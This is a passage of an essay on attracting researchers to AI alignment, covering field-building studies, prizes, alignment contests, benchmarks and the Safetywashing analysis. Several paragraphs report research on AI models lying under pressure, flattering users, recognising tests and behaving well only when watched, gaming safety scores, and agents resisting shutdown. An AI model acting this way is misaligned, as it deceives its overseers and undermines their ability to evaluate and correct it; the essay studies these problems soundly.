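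The Swiss report *L'ordinateur quantique* is more cynical about the newcomers' motives. It lists fascination and usefulness, but gives more weight to money and to what it calls scientific recycling, in which physicists find a new use for old questions about quantum mechanics. It describes the interest in the field as a fashion and predicts that the number of papers will fall within a few years. That prediction was wrong, since Ichikawa's figures show a plateau from 2004 to 2013 and then rapid growth, but its suspicions about motives may still have been right for some researchers.

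This history supports Irving only in part. Feynman's and Deutsch's questions attracted very few people in thirteen years, and factoring had been a well-posed problem for much longer. Most newcomers arrived after an answer showed them that the subject mattered and that progress was possible. Before 1994, the open questions mainly kept a few people, such as Simon and Shor, working until one of them succeeded. A good list of alignment problems might do the same, and the larger influx would then depend on someone solving one in a way that impresses people outside the field.

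### What came before ten fields could sustain themselves

Snodin and Kinniment looked at ten academic fields that set out to build a technology. They asked when each became self-sustaining, meaning that it could attract money and expertise without relying on one small group of people or funders. They judged that eight had become self-sustaining: artificial intelligence, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, DNA nanotechnology, genetic circuits and clean meat, which is grown from animal cells. The other two were atomically precise manufacturing and a programme to reverse ageing. For each year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020, they recorded whether each of 29 factors was present.

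| Usually appeared in the 20 years before a field could sustain itself | Often still absent when it could |
|---|---|
| Funding from sources that accept a high risk of failure | A prestigious advocate |
| Practical designs and early prototypes | International competition |
| Researchers in regular contact | General public awareness |
| A high-profile paper | An idea that easily captures the imagination |
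| A sense that progress is possible and would matter | Signs that governments think it important |
| Powerful people who want the technology | Commercial products |

The eight fields took between 5 and 63 years to become self-sustaining after the first deliberate work on the technology, with a median of 18. The other two had still not done so after 31 and 40 years, and an estimate that accounts for them gives a mean of 31. Quantum computing took much less time after Shor's result. Snodin and Kinniment thought the field could not yet sustain itself in 1993 but could by 1996.

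Quantum computing was the only one of the ten cases in which a theoretical result, Shor's algorithm, dramatically changed how important the technology seemed. DNA nanotechnology grew because Ned Seeman produced experimental results for about twenty years, until others saw enough to join him. Several governments hurried into fusion research after a false report in 1951 that somebody had achieved fusion. A televised tasting of a laboratory-grown burger in 2013 helped the field of clean meat. Shor's algorithm is therefore an unusual precedent for anyone hoping for a similar result in alignment.

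No single factor was enough. All eight successful fields had funding that tolerated failure, but some had it for more than ten years before they could sustain themselves, and the two unsuccessful fields also had it for a decade or more. The total number of factors was a better predictor. A field with fewer than 13 was unlikely to become self-sustaining in the following year, and one with more than 20 was quite likely to. Snodin tentatively concludes that someone trying to build a field should find out which factors are missing and supply them.

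The two unsuccessful fields had no prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because atomically precise manufacturing is essentially the molecular nanotechnology that Muehlhauser also chose as an example of failure, so the two studies partly rest on the same case. Snodin adds that he and Kinniment knew of both fields through communities that favour very ambitious technologies, and that such technologies may be especially likely to meet this opposition.

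Snodin acknowledges other weaknesses. Most fields received 10 to 20 hours of research, largely through Wikipedia and web searches. The person who recorded the factors for a field also decided when it had become self-sustaining, and may have leaned towards a year in which several factors appeared together. Some factors, such as having researchers in contact with one another, are present in a self-sustaining field almost by definition. The link with the number of factors held when Snodin dropped three fields at random or shifted the dates by a few years, but he does not claim that any factor caused growth. The absence of a factor shows only that a field can manage without it. The same factor may still help another field, as Feynman's interest probably helped quantum computing.

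### What happens to a topic after a prize

Prizes provide many more cases to study. A prize shows other researchers that a committee of experts considers a result important, so it might draw them into the topic, as Shor's algorithm did on a larger scale. It might equally suggest that the best work is finished. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) tested these possibilities in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, using 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007.

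They linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each with five topics from the same discipline that had not won. The matches had to have grown in the same way in each of the ten years before the prize, on six measures that included the number of papers, the number of newcomers and the number of star scientists, defined as the most cited 5% of a discipline. After the prize, they compared the topics with this formula:

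Δ(*t*) = log *Y*(*t*) − log *Ỹ*(*t*)

Here *Y* is the prizewinning topic's figure on one measure *t* years after the prize, *Ỹ* is the average figure for its five matches, and the logarithms are natural ones. If the two are equal, Δ is zero. To turn Δ into a percentage, raise *e* (about 2.718) to the power Δ and subtract 1. For newcomers after ten years, Δ was 0.3129, so the prizewinning topics were ahead by

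*e*^0.3129 − 1 ≈ 1.367 − 1 = 0.367, or about 37%.

A topic whose matches attracted 100 newcomers in that year would have attracted about 137. The other measures also rose:

| Measure, ten years after the prize | Δ | Lead over matched topics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.3351 | 40% |
| Citations | 0.2825 | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 0.2232 | 25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | 0.4366 | 55% |
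| Newcomers | 0.3129 | 37% |
| Star scientists | 0.3878 | 47% |

About 46% of the newcomers were beginners, so more than half had probably published on something else before. The prizewinning topics' largest lead over their matched topics was in the number of people who stayed, and targeted grants seem to do badly at keeping people. But these are averages, and only 60% of the prizewinning topics grew more than their matches.

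Jin and colleagues also checked whether more funding explained the winning topics' growth. They could trace NIH grants for 2,853 of the topics. Before the prize, these topics had the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less, and it stayed flat afterwards while the topics grew. This counts against NIH money as the explanation, at least in medicine, but it leaves out every other funder.

Topics also grew more when the winner's work on them was recent, when the prize was specific to one discipline and when it came with money. Recency mattered most, and a one-standard-deviation increase in it was associated with a 13.8% rise in the Δ for newcomers. Brian Uzzi told Physics World (*Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*) that a prize for recent work makes people expect a boom, whereas one for older work may suggest that the best opportunities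 have gone.

In the same interview Uzzi said that prizes, not money, drive science, but his paper describes its tests as non-causal. A committee may choose a topic because its members can see that it is about to grow quickly. Two topics can grow at the same rate for ten years even though only one has just produced a powerful new method. That method would attract researchers and impress the committee, whether or not the prize had any influence. Shor won the Nevanlinna Prize in 1998, and few people would attribute the later growth of quantum computing to the prize. The timing adds to the doubt, because the extra growth began within a year, and someone who took up a topic because of a prize would usually need longer than that to learn it and publish.

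Jin and colleagues counted an average of about four topics per award as prizewinning, some of which may have had little to do with the winning work. Including unrelated topics would tend to hide a real effect, so a prize's effect on the topic it honours could be larger than they found, or there could be none. A funder could test this by choosing at random among equally deserving topics, but prize committees are unlikely to agree to that.

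If prizes do attract researchers, computer science is at a disadvantage, because it has few major prizes for its size. *The “Missing Nobels”* (Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule, 2026) screened about 2,700 international prizes and ranked the 99 most prestigious. Each year physics and astronomy receive about five of these awards for every thousand academics at leading US universities, compared with about 1.4 for computer science. None of the 99 is specifically for artificial intelligence. Only three favour early or mid-career researchers, and of the 91 that include money, only four put any conditions on how the winner spends it.

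New prizes can still become important, since half of the 99 date from after 1980 and a third from after 2000. Founders now seem to need to offer more money for a prize to get noticed, but the Fields Medal for mathematicians under 40 ranks fifth and pays only 15,000 Canadian dollars. Fields differ in how much they depend on prizes, so Agarwal and colleagues do not claim that computer scientists lack incentives. High salaries in industry probably matter more than prizes to many computer scientists. A prize for recent alignment research by younger academics would still fill a gap and have most of the features associated with growth in the earlier study.

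### Alignment's own contests

Some sponsors state a problem and promise money for solving it, as the British government did in the eighteenth century when it sought a way to find longitude at sea. Citing earlier research, Agarwal and colleagues note that such contests depend heavily on how the organisers define the problem and who may enter. Two alignment contests also offered money for solving stated problems.

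The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work, based its contest on a problem that Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera would show after each possible plan, and people pick the plan whose predicted picture looks best. If a thief put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, the picture would look fine, although the system's internal calculations might show that the diamond was gone. The aim is to train a second component, called the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

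People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that answers truthfully gives the same answers as one that reports whatever a person watching the camera would believe. The two differ only when the camera misleads, which is when a true answer is most needed. A solution is a training method that reliably produces the truthful reporter. ARC tested proposals by looking for a counterexample, a conceivable case in which the method would produce the other reporter. An outsider could understand these rules in an afternoon. The formal version leaves out how likely each counterexample is, so a method that fails ARC's test might still work on every system anyone builds.

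In early 2022 ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for good proposals to solve an alignment problem, and it received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes, none above $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody solved the problem. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches that its researchers had already considered. The contest shows that a clear problem can attract many attempts, but ARC grouped the proposals by approach and not by the entrants' backgrounds, so we can't tell from the results how many entrants were new to alignment.

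Research on the problem continued after the contest ended. Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for signals of truth and falsehood in a model's internal activity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, and the researchers tested whether they could still recover the right answers from the models' internal activity. Both teams already worked on machine learning, so ARC's statement of the problem probably influenced what machine learning researchers studied more than it brought in specialists from other fields.

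The AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, offered prizes of up to $100,000 for work on two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. The other was how to design a capable agent that will shut down on command and will not try to influence whether anyone gives the command. The second problem is easy to express in decision theory, the study of rational choice, and one of the winning entries came from Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who had worked on population ethics. Thornley later published on the shutdown problem in a philosophy journal and then ran experiments with artificial agents.

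He is the kind of mover Irving has in mind, and he stayed in the field. But he also held a fellowship for philosophers at the Center for AI Safety around that time, so the contest was at most one of the things that drew him in. A cash prize suits people who can afford to work for months without knowing whether they will be paid, which favours beginners and amateurs over professors with a laboratory to run.

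### When AI systems solve the problems

Clearly stated problems are also easier for AI systems to attempt, and in late 2026 these systems settled several famous ones. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof, with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, followed in November. The same month, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on most inputs. The startup's system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

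On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that computer proof checkers verified a formal version.

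These results may weaken the case for recruiting theorists with open problems. A complexity theorist may hesitate to spend months learning about debate if a machine could prove her target theorem first. A funder who only wants the theorem could pay for computing time instead. But the same machines can also prove theorems in her old field, which may make her more willing to leave it.

The invented numbers from the earlier example help to compare these effects. Staying was worth 10 units to her, success in alignment 16, and a return to her old field after failing 6, with a cost of 1 for learning the subject. She moved if her chance of success, *p*, was above 0.5. Suppose AI takes 2 units off the value of working in her old field, whether she stays there or returns to it. She now gains by moving when

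16*p* + 4(1 − *p*) − 1 > 8,

that is, when *p* is above about 0.42. If AI takes 2 units off success in alignment as well, the 16 becomes 14 and the threshold goes back to 0.5. Automation therefore encourages her to move only if it devalues her old work more than the new. It may also change *p*, which could rise if she can use AI tools herself or fall if she has to compete with them.

Alignment theory may not be well protected from automation. By June 2026 Irving had left the institute and co-founded Resolution, a research organisation working on the alignment of superintelligence. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, he called theory unusually easy to automate, because models can propose conjectures, search for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs. The interview nonetheless describes a plan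 to hire excellent mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists to work with AI systems. The plan makes sense if the scarce skill is now choosing what to prove. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about random failures follows from its assumptions, but not whether a real system's failures are random.

An answer found by a machine might also attract researchers. Atomic physicists took up quantum computing because Shor's algorithm gave them a reason to build a quantum computer, and they would have had the same reason if a machine had found the algorithm. A surprising theorem about debate could give experimenters a method to test on real models and human judges, and those tests take longer than checking a proof. It is too early for publication records to show whether the mathematicians whose problems were solved in the autumn of 2026 are changing subject. A prize for proofs now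 looks like a poor way to attract them, since an AI company could win it without anyone changing field. A prize for turning a vague worry about AI into a precise question would be harder to judge, but Irving thinks sharpening the main open questions about how hard alignment is would be valuable in itself.

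## The case for benchmarks, data and shared tools

When the Alignment Research Center ran its contest, its researchers had to read every proposal and look for the flaw in it. Anyone can attempt a benchmark, and a computer can score and rank the results without a panel of judges. Most machine-learning research already works this way, and some researchers think alignment would attract many more people if it had good benchmarks.

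### How a benchmark lets outsiders in

Suppose a physicist wants to try her methods on speech recognition, and the field has no benchmarks. She has to record people talking, pay someone to transcribe the recordings and choose a measure of accuracy. Then she has to convince referees who have never heard of her that the test was fair. A benchmark provides the recordings, the transcripts and the measure. If the best published system gets 15% of the words wrong and hers gets 12%, a referee can see the improvement without knowing or trusting her.

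A benchmark also lets her find out quickly whether her methods work, perhaps within weeks and before she has given up anything in physics. Without agreed measures, she might need years to learn whether anyone in the field values her work. For the theorist in the earlier example, a benchmark would make the subject easier to learn and reduce what she loses if the attempt fails.

### Speech recognition and ImageNet

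The practice spread through American military funding of speech research. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, complained that speech researchers spent a lot of money on elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything. The US provided little funding for the subject between 1975 and 1986. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), then revived the funding on the condition that every team work on the same task with the same data and that NIST score the results.

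Many researchers disliked this at first, and some felt they were back at primary school. But teams that had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and many groups joined without DARPA money. In a 2011 talk abstract for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the linguist Mark Liberman wrote that these common tasks began as a safeguard against fraud, but that their most important effects might be lower barriers to entry and faster communication between scientists. In *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), he also credited them with creating large research communities that crossed organisational and national boundaries.

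Liberman works at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes much of the shared data, so he is not a neutral source. The benchmarks also came with new funding, as the UK institute's list of problems did, so it is hard to say how many people were drawn by the benchmarks and how many by the money. The groups that joined without funding are the best evidence that benchmarks attract researchers, but nobody seems to have counted them.

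ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released in 2009, did something similar for computer vision. From 2010 to 2017, teams competed each year to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, a kind of program that most vision researchers then considered unpromising. Its five best guesses missed the correct category for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. The organisers counted 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014. Vision researchers could not easily dismiss so large a gap on a test they had all accepted, and within a few years most of them were using neural networks. As in quantum computing, a striking result seems to have persuaded more people than the open question had, but the benchmark let everyone see how striking it was.

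### Protein structure and the growth of a contest

The contest with the best participation records is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, in biology. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and working out a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. CASP entrants predict the shapes of proteins whose structures experimenters have worked out, or soon will, but have not made public, so entrants cannot tune their methods to the answers. Independent scientists assess the predictions.

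CASP began in 1994 with 35 groups and just over 100 predictions, and the organisers have repeated it every two years. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, the report on the seventh contest, gives the count of groups for each round up to then:

| Year | Groups |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 35 |
| 1996 | 70 |
| 1998 | 98 |
| 2000 | 163 |
| 2002 | 215 |
| 2004 | 228 |
| 2006 | 253 |

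Participation in CASP rose sevenfold in twelve years, with most of the growth in the first eight. Computational biology was expanding anyway, so the contest can't explain all of that growth, and the totals don't show how many entrants had previously worked on something else. But at least one famous outsider did enter. DeepMind, an AI company then known mainly for game-playing programs, came first in 2018, the first time it took part. Two years later, its AlphaFold2 system largely solved the problem for single proteins, according to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*.

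After its original problem was nearly solved, CASP moved on to harder targets. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* lists RNA, DNA and large assemblies of several molecules among the contest's current tasks. In 2024, 110 research groups from 22 countries took part. One laboratory can enter several methods, so CASP also lists 209 registrations for that year, which is probably closer to how the organisers counted in the past. Interest therefore seems to have held up fairly well, though it had stopped growing.

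Publishing data, even very good data, does not guarantee that anyone will come to work on it. Speech recognition, ImageNet and CASP are famous because they worked, but many public data sets attract almost nobody. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reviewed 204 papers in a field that studies data on how students learn, and found that a few of the 172 data sets accounted for much of the reuse. Two data sets that had won a conference prize for the best data set each appeared in six of the papers, and another winner appeared in only one.

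### The Kinect sensor

Cheaper tools can also bring people in, and there are natural experiments on this. In November 2010 Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its Xbox games console. Hackers soon released free software that connected it to other devices, which gave researchers a cheap way to record movement in three dimensions. Before that, they had to write their own complicated programs to extract movement from camera images. Because Microsoft had designed the sensor for games, its arrival had little to do with what researchers were already planning.

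Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers’ Trajectories*, used the launch to study engineers and computer scientists, comparing the four years before it with the four years after. Insiders had already published on motion sensing before the launch, while outsiders first did so afterwards. Each group was matched with researchers who had published at a similar rate.

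| | Papers a year, before | Papers a year, after |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | 1.07 | 1.68 |
| Their matches | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Insiders | 1.18 | 1.25 |
| Their matches | 1.21 | 1.15 |

The outsiders' output rose by 57% while their matches' output fell by 6%, leaving the outsiders about two thirds ahead. A model that also adjusts for age and individual differences puts the gain at 65% for outsiders and 9% for insiders. Weighting papers by citations gives similar results, so the outsiders were not simply publishing weaker work.

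Outsiders also worked on a wider range of subjects. Furman and Teodoridis used a program to sort papers into about 50 topics based on the words in their abstracts. Outsiders covered 43% more topics a year than their matches, or roughly one more topic each, while insiders covered only 5% more. One outsider who had studied sound waves began combining sound and video to detect seizures in infants. Even without counting papers on motion sensing, outsiders published 36% more than their matches.

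The sensor alone does not easily explain that last figure. A cheap camera might give researchers ideas for other projects, but the figure could also come from how the study selected its group. Someone who publishes many papers is more likely to have one on motion sensing, so a group chosen for having taken up the subject will include people who were becoming more productive anyway. Matching on output before the launch does not remove this problem, so the true effect on outsiders is probably smaller than 65%.

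Counts of new authors avoid the problem. The number of people who first appeared in the engineering database with at least one paper on motion sensing rose from 1,188 in 2009 to 2,985 in 2014. The number who first appeared with papers on other subjects was about 120,000 in both years. Most of these people were probably beginners, so the sensor seems to have affected what students chose to work on as well as what established researchers did.

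The Kinect was also cheap and heavily advertised, and Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effects of price and publicity from the effect of automating a difficult task. *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, a study of the same event, found that outside specialists often entered the field by working with generalists, researchers with broader knowledge, so a tool may still need someone to introduce it to potential users.

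### The research mice

The other experiment concerned mice. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for altering mouse genes. A laboratory that wanted to use mice altered in these ways needed a costly licence and had to report its research to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999 NIH negotiated agreements that largely removed these conditions for academics. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), academics then had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee.

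The agreements left out mice made by other methods, which gave economists a comparison. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) followed 2,171 kinds of mice, each announced in a paper. Scientists who use a mouse normally cite its paper, so citations show who used it and for what. After the agreements, citations to the Cre-lox and Onco papers rose by 30% relative to citations to the papers on other mice. The gain was 22% in the first three years when an effect was likely and 43% after that.

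Most of the growth came from people who had not used the mouse before:

| Rise in citations, by | New to that mouse | Already linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | 38% | 13% (not significant) |
| Institution | 27% | 13% |
| Journal | 38% | 20% |
| Keyword | 26% | Slight fall (not significant) |

The keywords suggest that researchers were using the mice to study new questions. In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also conclude that openness encouraged new researchers to enter and explore more varied lines of work. Easier access did not seem to discourage people from developing new Cre-lox and Onco mice.

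But "new" here means new to a particular mouse. A geneticist who had worked with other mice for twenty years would count, so the study is clearer evidence that people adopted a tool than that they changed fields. Some researchers may also have switched from mice outside the agreements, which would exaggerate the difference between the two groups. The agreements covered only 130 of the 2,171 mice. The result is encouraging because the effect grew over time, whereas recipients of targeted grants tended to drift back to their old subjects.

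For alignment, the nearest equivalent would be access to capable models, including their internal workings. Some companies keep their best models closed, but others publish models that anyone can download and study. A university group can use these to test an idea without asking a company for permission, although the results may not hold for the strongest systems. If better access to models has the same effect as better access to the mice did, newcomers would use the models to study many different questions, only some of them related to alignment.

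### What benchmarks cost a field

Benchmarks tend to concentrate research, the opposite of what cheap tools do, because people who compete on the same test work on the same thing. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied which data sets machine-learning papers used between 2015 and 2020. Within most tasks, researchers increasingly relied on a few data sets, often borrowed from other tasks. Data sets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Research on language was a partial exception, with more new data sets and less borrowing.

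Some concentration on the same benchmarks is useful, since methods are hard to compare if each has its own test. It does harm when a whole field judges which problems are worth studying by what data is available. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) found this happening with a popular archive at the University of California, Irvine. The archive mostly held problems in which a program sorts examples into categories or predicts a number, and researchers neglected other kinds. In 1992, the journal editor Jaime Carbonell had already complained that people were reporting percentages on the Irvine data without asking whether their programs would help with any larger task.

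A high score may also overstate a program's ability. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes how programs can exploit accidental patterns in a data set. For instance, if every photograph of a cow in a collection were taken on grass, a program could score well by detecting grass. Researchers sometimes respond by building harder data sets without the accidental clues, but the survey concludes that this solves few of the other problems with how the field uses data.

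Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, connect these costs to recruitment. They argue that DARPA's benchmarks made it clear what an AI researcher was supposed to do, which let the field absorb new people quickly. They say the same system later discouraged researchers from exploring anything except larger versions of the methods that were already winning. ImageNet complicates this argument because it revived an approach that most of the field had rejected. A benchmark can help an unpopular method that already scores well, but not one that needs ten years of work before it scores well, or one whose advantages the test doesn't measure.

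### Turning safety into a score

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has long wanted to bring machine-learning researchers into safety by giving them things to measure. In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 essay series, he and Thomas Woodside argue that these researchers are very good at improving results on a metric once they have agreed on it, and don't need to share anyone's fears about the future to want to do so. Safety researchers, they conclude, should therefore turn their concerns into measurable tasks. The center later offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks.

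A benchmark would reach people whom a philosophical argument would not, and they would have to change very little about how they work. This also fits the finding that scientists mostly apply for grants close to their existing research. But its score has to measure safety. If the score rises whenever a model becomes generally more capable, newcomers will be doing the same work as before, and AI companies will improve it without trying.

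Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this for the benchmarks then in use. Hendrycks was one of the authors. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put each test on the same scale. They then combined the twelve results into a single capability score for each model *i*:

*C*(*i*) = Σ *B*(*i*, *j*) × *w*(*j*)

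Here *B* is the model's score on test *j*, and *w* is the weight given to that test. A standard technique, principal component analysis, chooses the weights that make the models' combined scores vary as much as possible. This combined score captured about 71% of the variation in the models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

Next they checked whether the models came in the same order on each safety benchmark as they did on capability, using Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models, if *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are no ties, this is

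*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ *n*(*n*² − 1).

If five models come in the same order on both lists, except that the top two swap places, two of the differences are 1 and the rest are 0, so *ρ* is 1 − 12/120, or 90%. A figure near zero would mean that capability does not predict the safety score, and a negative one would mean that more capable models tend to do worse. Ren and colleagues repeated the calculation with the computing power used to train each model.

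| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% | 77.2% |
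| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventures | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two of the capability tests was 67.5%. By that standard, the first five benchmarks in the table measured general ability about as well as the capability tests did. A company could train a larger model, watch its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety, which the paper calls safetywashing. The bottom two results are more worrying in another way, because the more capable models flattered users more and behaved worse in the games.

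A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on the scoring formula as on the subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Ren and colleagues tested two common measures of calibration on the same questions. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. They conclude that nobody should rely on intuition to judge whether a benchmark measures safety, and that benchmark designers should publish its correlation with capability.

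Their test has limits. It used models ranging from half a billion parameters to more than a hundred times that size. Across so wide a range, two scores may rise together even if they don't among the leading models, where safety matters most. The paper also points out that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a meaningless test would have one too.

The test also seems unfair to research on supervising stronger systems. QuALITY and GPQA supply hard questions for experiments on methods such as debate. Those experiments test whether a judge who hears a debate gets more of the questions right than a judge who doesn't, and the correlation of GPQA scores with capability is irrelevant to that comparison. Ren and colleagues accept the same reasoning for the Brier score, which they think can be useful for comparing techniques on a single model. They object that researchers had not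 yet built evaluations that separated better supervision from better answers. They also noted that this line of work had attracted effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but few others. If Hendrycks's argument is right, we would expect a subject without a distinctive score to attract few others, although there are other possible reasons.

### What later work found

Several of the same researchers showed in 2025 that a better measure was possible. Their MASK benchmark uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes, then tests whether it contradicts that belief when given a reason to. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is counted as mistaken, not lying. Larger models were more factually accurate but no more honest, and many of the leading ones lied readily under pressure. Newcomers can therefore work on honesty, a problem that larger models alone will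 not solve.

Models can often recognise a test, and this problem had also become more serious by then. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. For a random pair with one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could get an excellent safety score and still be dangerous.

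Training can also raise a score without changing much else. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained some older Claude models on cases similar to those in a test of misbehaviour. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training on broader material, such as advice to people with ethical dilemmas, improved behaviour even in situations very different from the training material. Researchers competing on a leaderboard would have a strong incentive to train on cases that resemble the test.

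So a safety score can rise because the model is more capable, because it detects that it is being tested, or because its developers trained it on similar cases. The *Safetywashing* correlations can reveal only the first of these. A benchmark that attracts many newcomers therefore also needs people to check what its scores mean, although no leaderboard tracks that work.

### How long a benchmark lasts

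Even a sound benchmark is of little use to newcomers once models score close to the maximum, which now happens very quickly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) was meant to be extremely hard, with questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists at the edge of their own subjects. In early 2025 the best model got 8% of them right. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The later model could use tools, so the two figures are hard to compare exactly, but there is clearly much less room for improvement now.

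That took 22 months. A professor who saw the exam when it came out could have spent the first year applying for a grant and hiring a student, and the student would still have had most of a doctorate left when the 22 months ended. The ImageNet contest ran for eight years, long enough for people to join, learn from one another's entries and build careers on the results.

Academics also had little part in the rise. Scores went up mainly because companies built better general models, and a university group with a clever method for one type of question could have lost its lead at the next release. The same would probably happen with a safety benchmark that closely tracks general capability. A benchmark that doesn't, such as a test of honesty under pressure, should last longer, because newcomers can still improve the scores after the models get better. The correlation with capability that *Safetywashing*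 recommends designers report may therefore also help a funder guess how long a benchmark will keep attracting researchers.

Organisers can try to renew a benchmark, as CASP does with proteins whose shapes are not yet public. Laboratories keep producing more of these proteins. An exam is harder to renew because somebody has to write every question. Humanity's Last Exam now has a refined version with 1,000 questions, but Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on it by October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis's *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*. For alignment, a contest closer to CASP might give entrants models with hidden faults to find. Its organisers could make new faulty models each year, and entrants could not look up the answers.

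Such contests would still suit AI agents as well as newcomers, and agents have already beaten experienced alignment researchers on some benchmarks. An outsider who joins alignment to improve a benchmark score may soon be competing with thousands of agents that never need to learn the field. She could contribute more by helping to decide what to measure. In *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found common weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined and measured what they were supposed to test. Psychologists and statisticians have worked on such problems for about a century, mostly with people as their subjects, but few of them have competed on a machine-learning benchmark.

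## The case for training beginners and hiring specialists

An established researcher who moves to alignment has to give up work she is known for, however good the grant, problem or benchmark that attracts her. Some funders would rather reach people before they become known for other work. They think fields grow mainly through students, postdocs and people in their first permanent jobs, and that money for converting professors would do more good if it went to beginners.

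### Skills, reputation and time

A professor can quickly tell which papers in her field matter and which methods will fail, and she has chosen students and collaborators to suit its problems. Most of this loses its value if she leaves. A doctoral student has to spend years learning some subject anyway, so by choosing alignment he gives up only the subject he would have learned instead. He also has longer to use what he learns. If it takes two years to become useful in alignment, a professor 15 years from retirement has 13 years left to work on it, while a student of 25 may have nearly 40. The student also has no reputation that could lose value, although whether the pivot penalty is smaller early in a career is an empirical question.

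Beginners also cost less. An early draft of Myers's study estimated that it takes an extra $1 million a year to move a biomedical scientist to a slightly different topic. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS programme, says each additional fellow costs $40,800, so the same money would train 24 fellows. This comparison is unfair to professors, who can run a research project from the start, whereas a fellow leaves after 12 weeks with much still to learn. Established people also move more often than the argument suggests, since beginners were only about 46% of newcomers to prizewinning topics.

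### Physicists who became biologists

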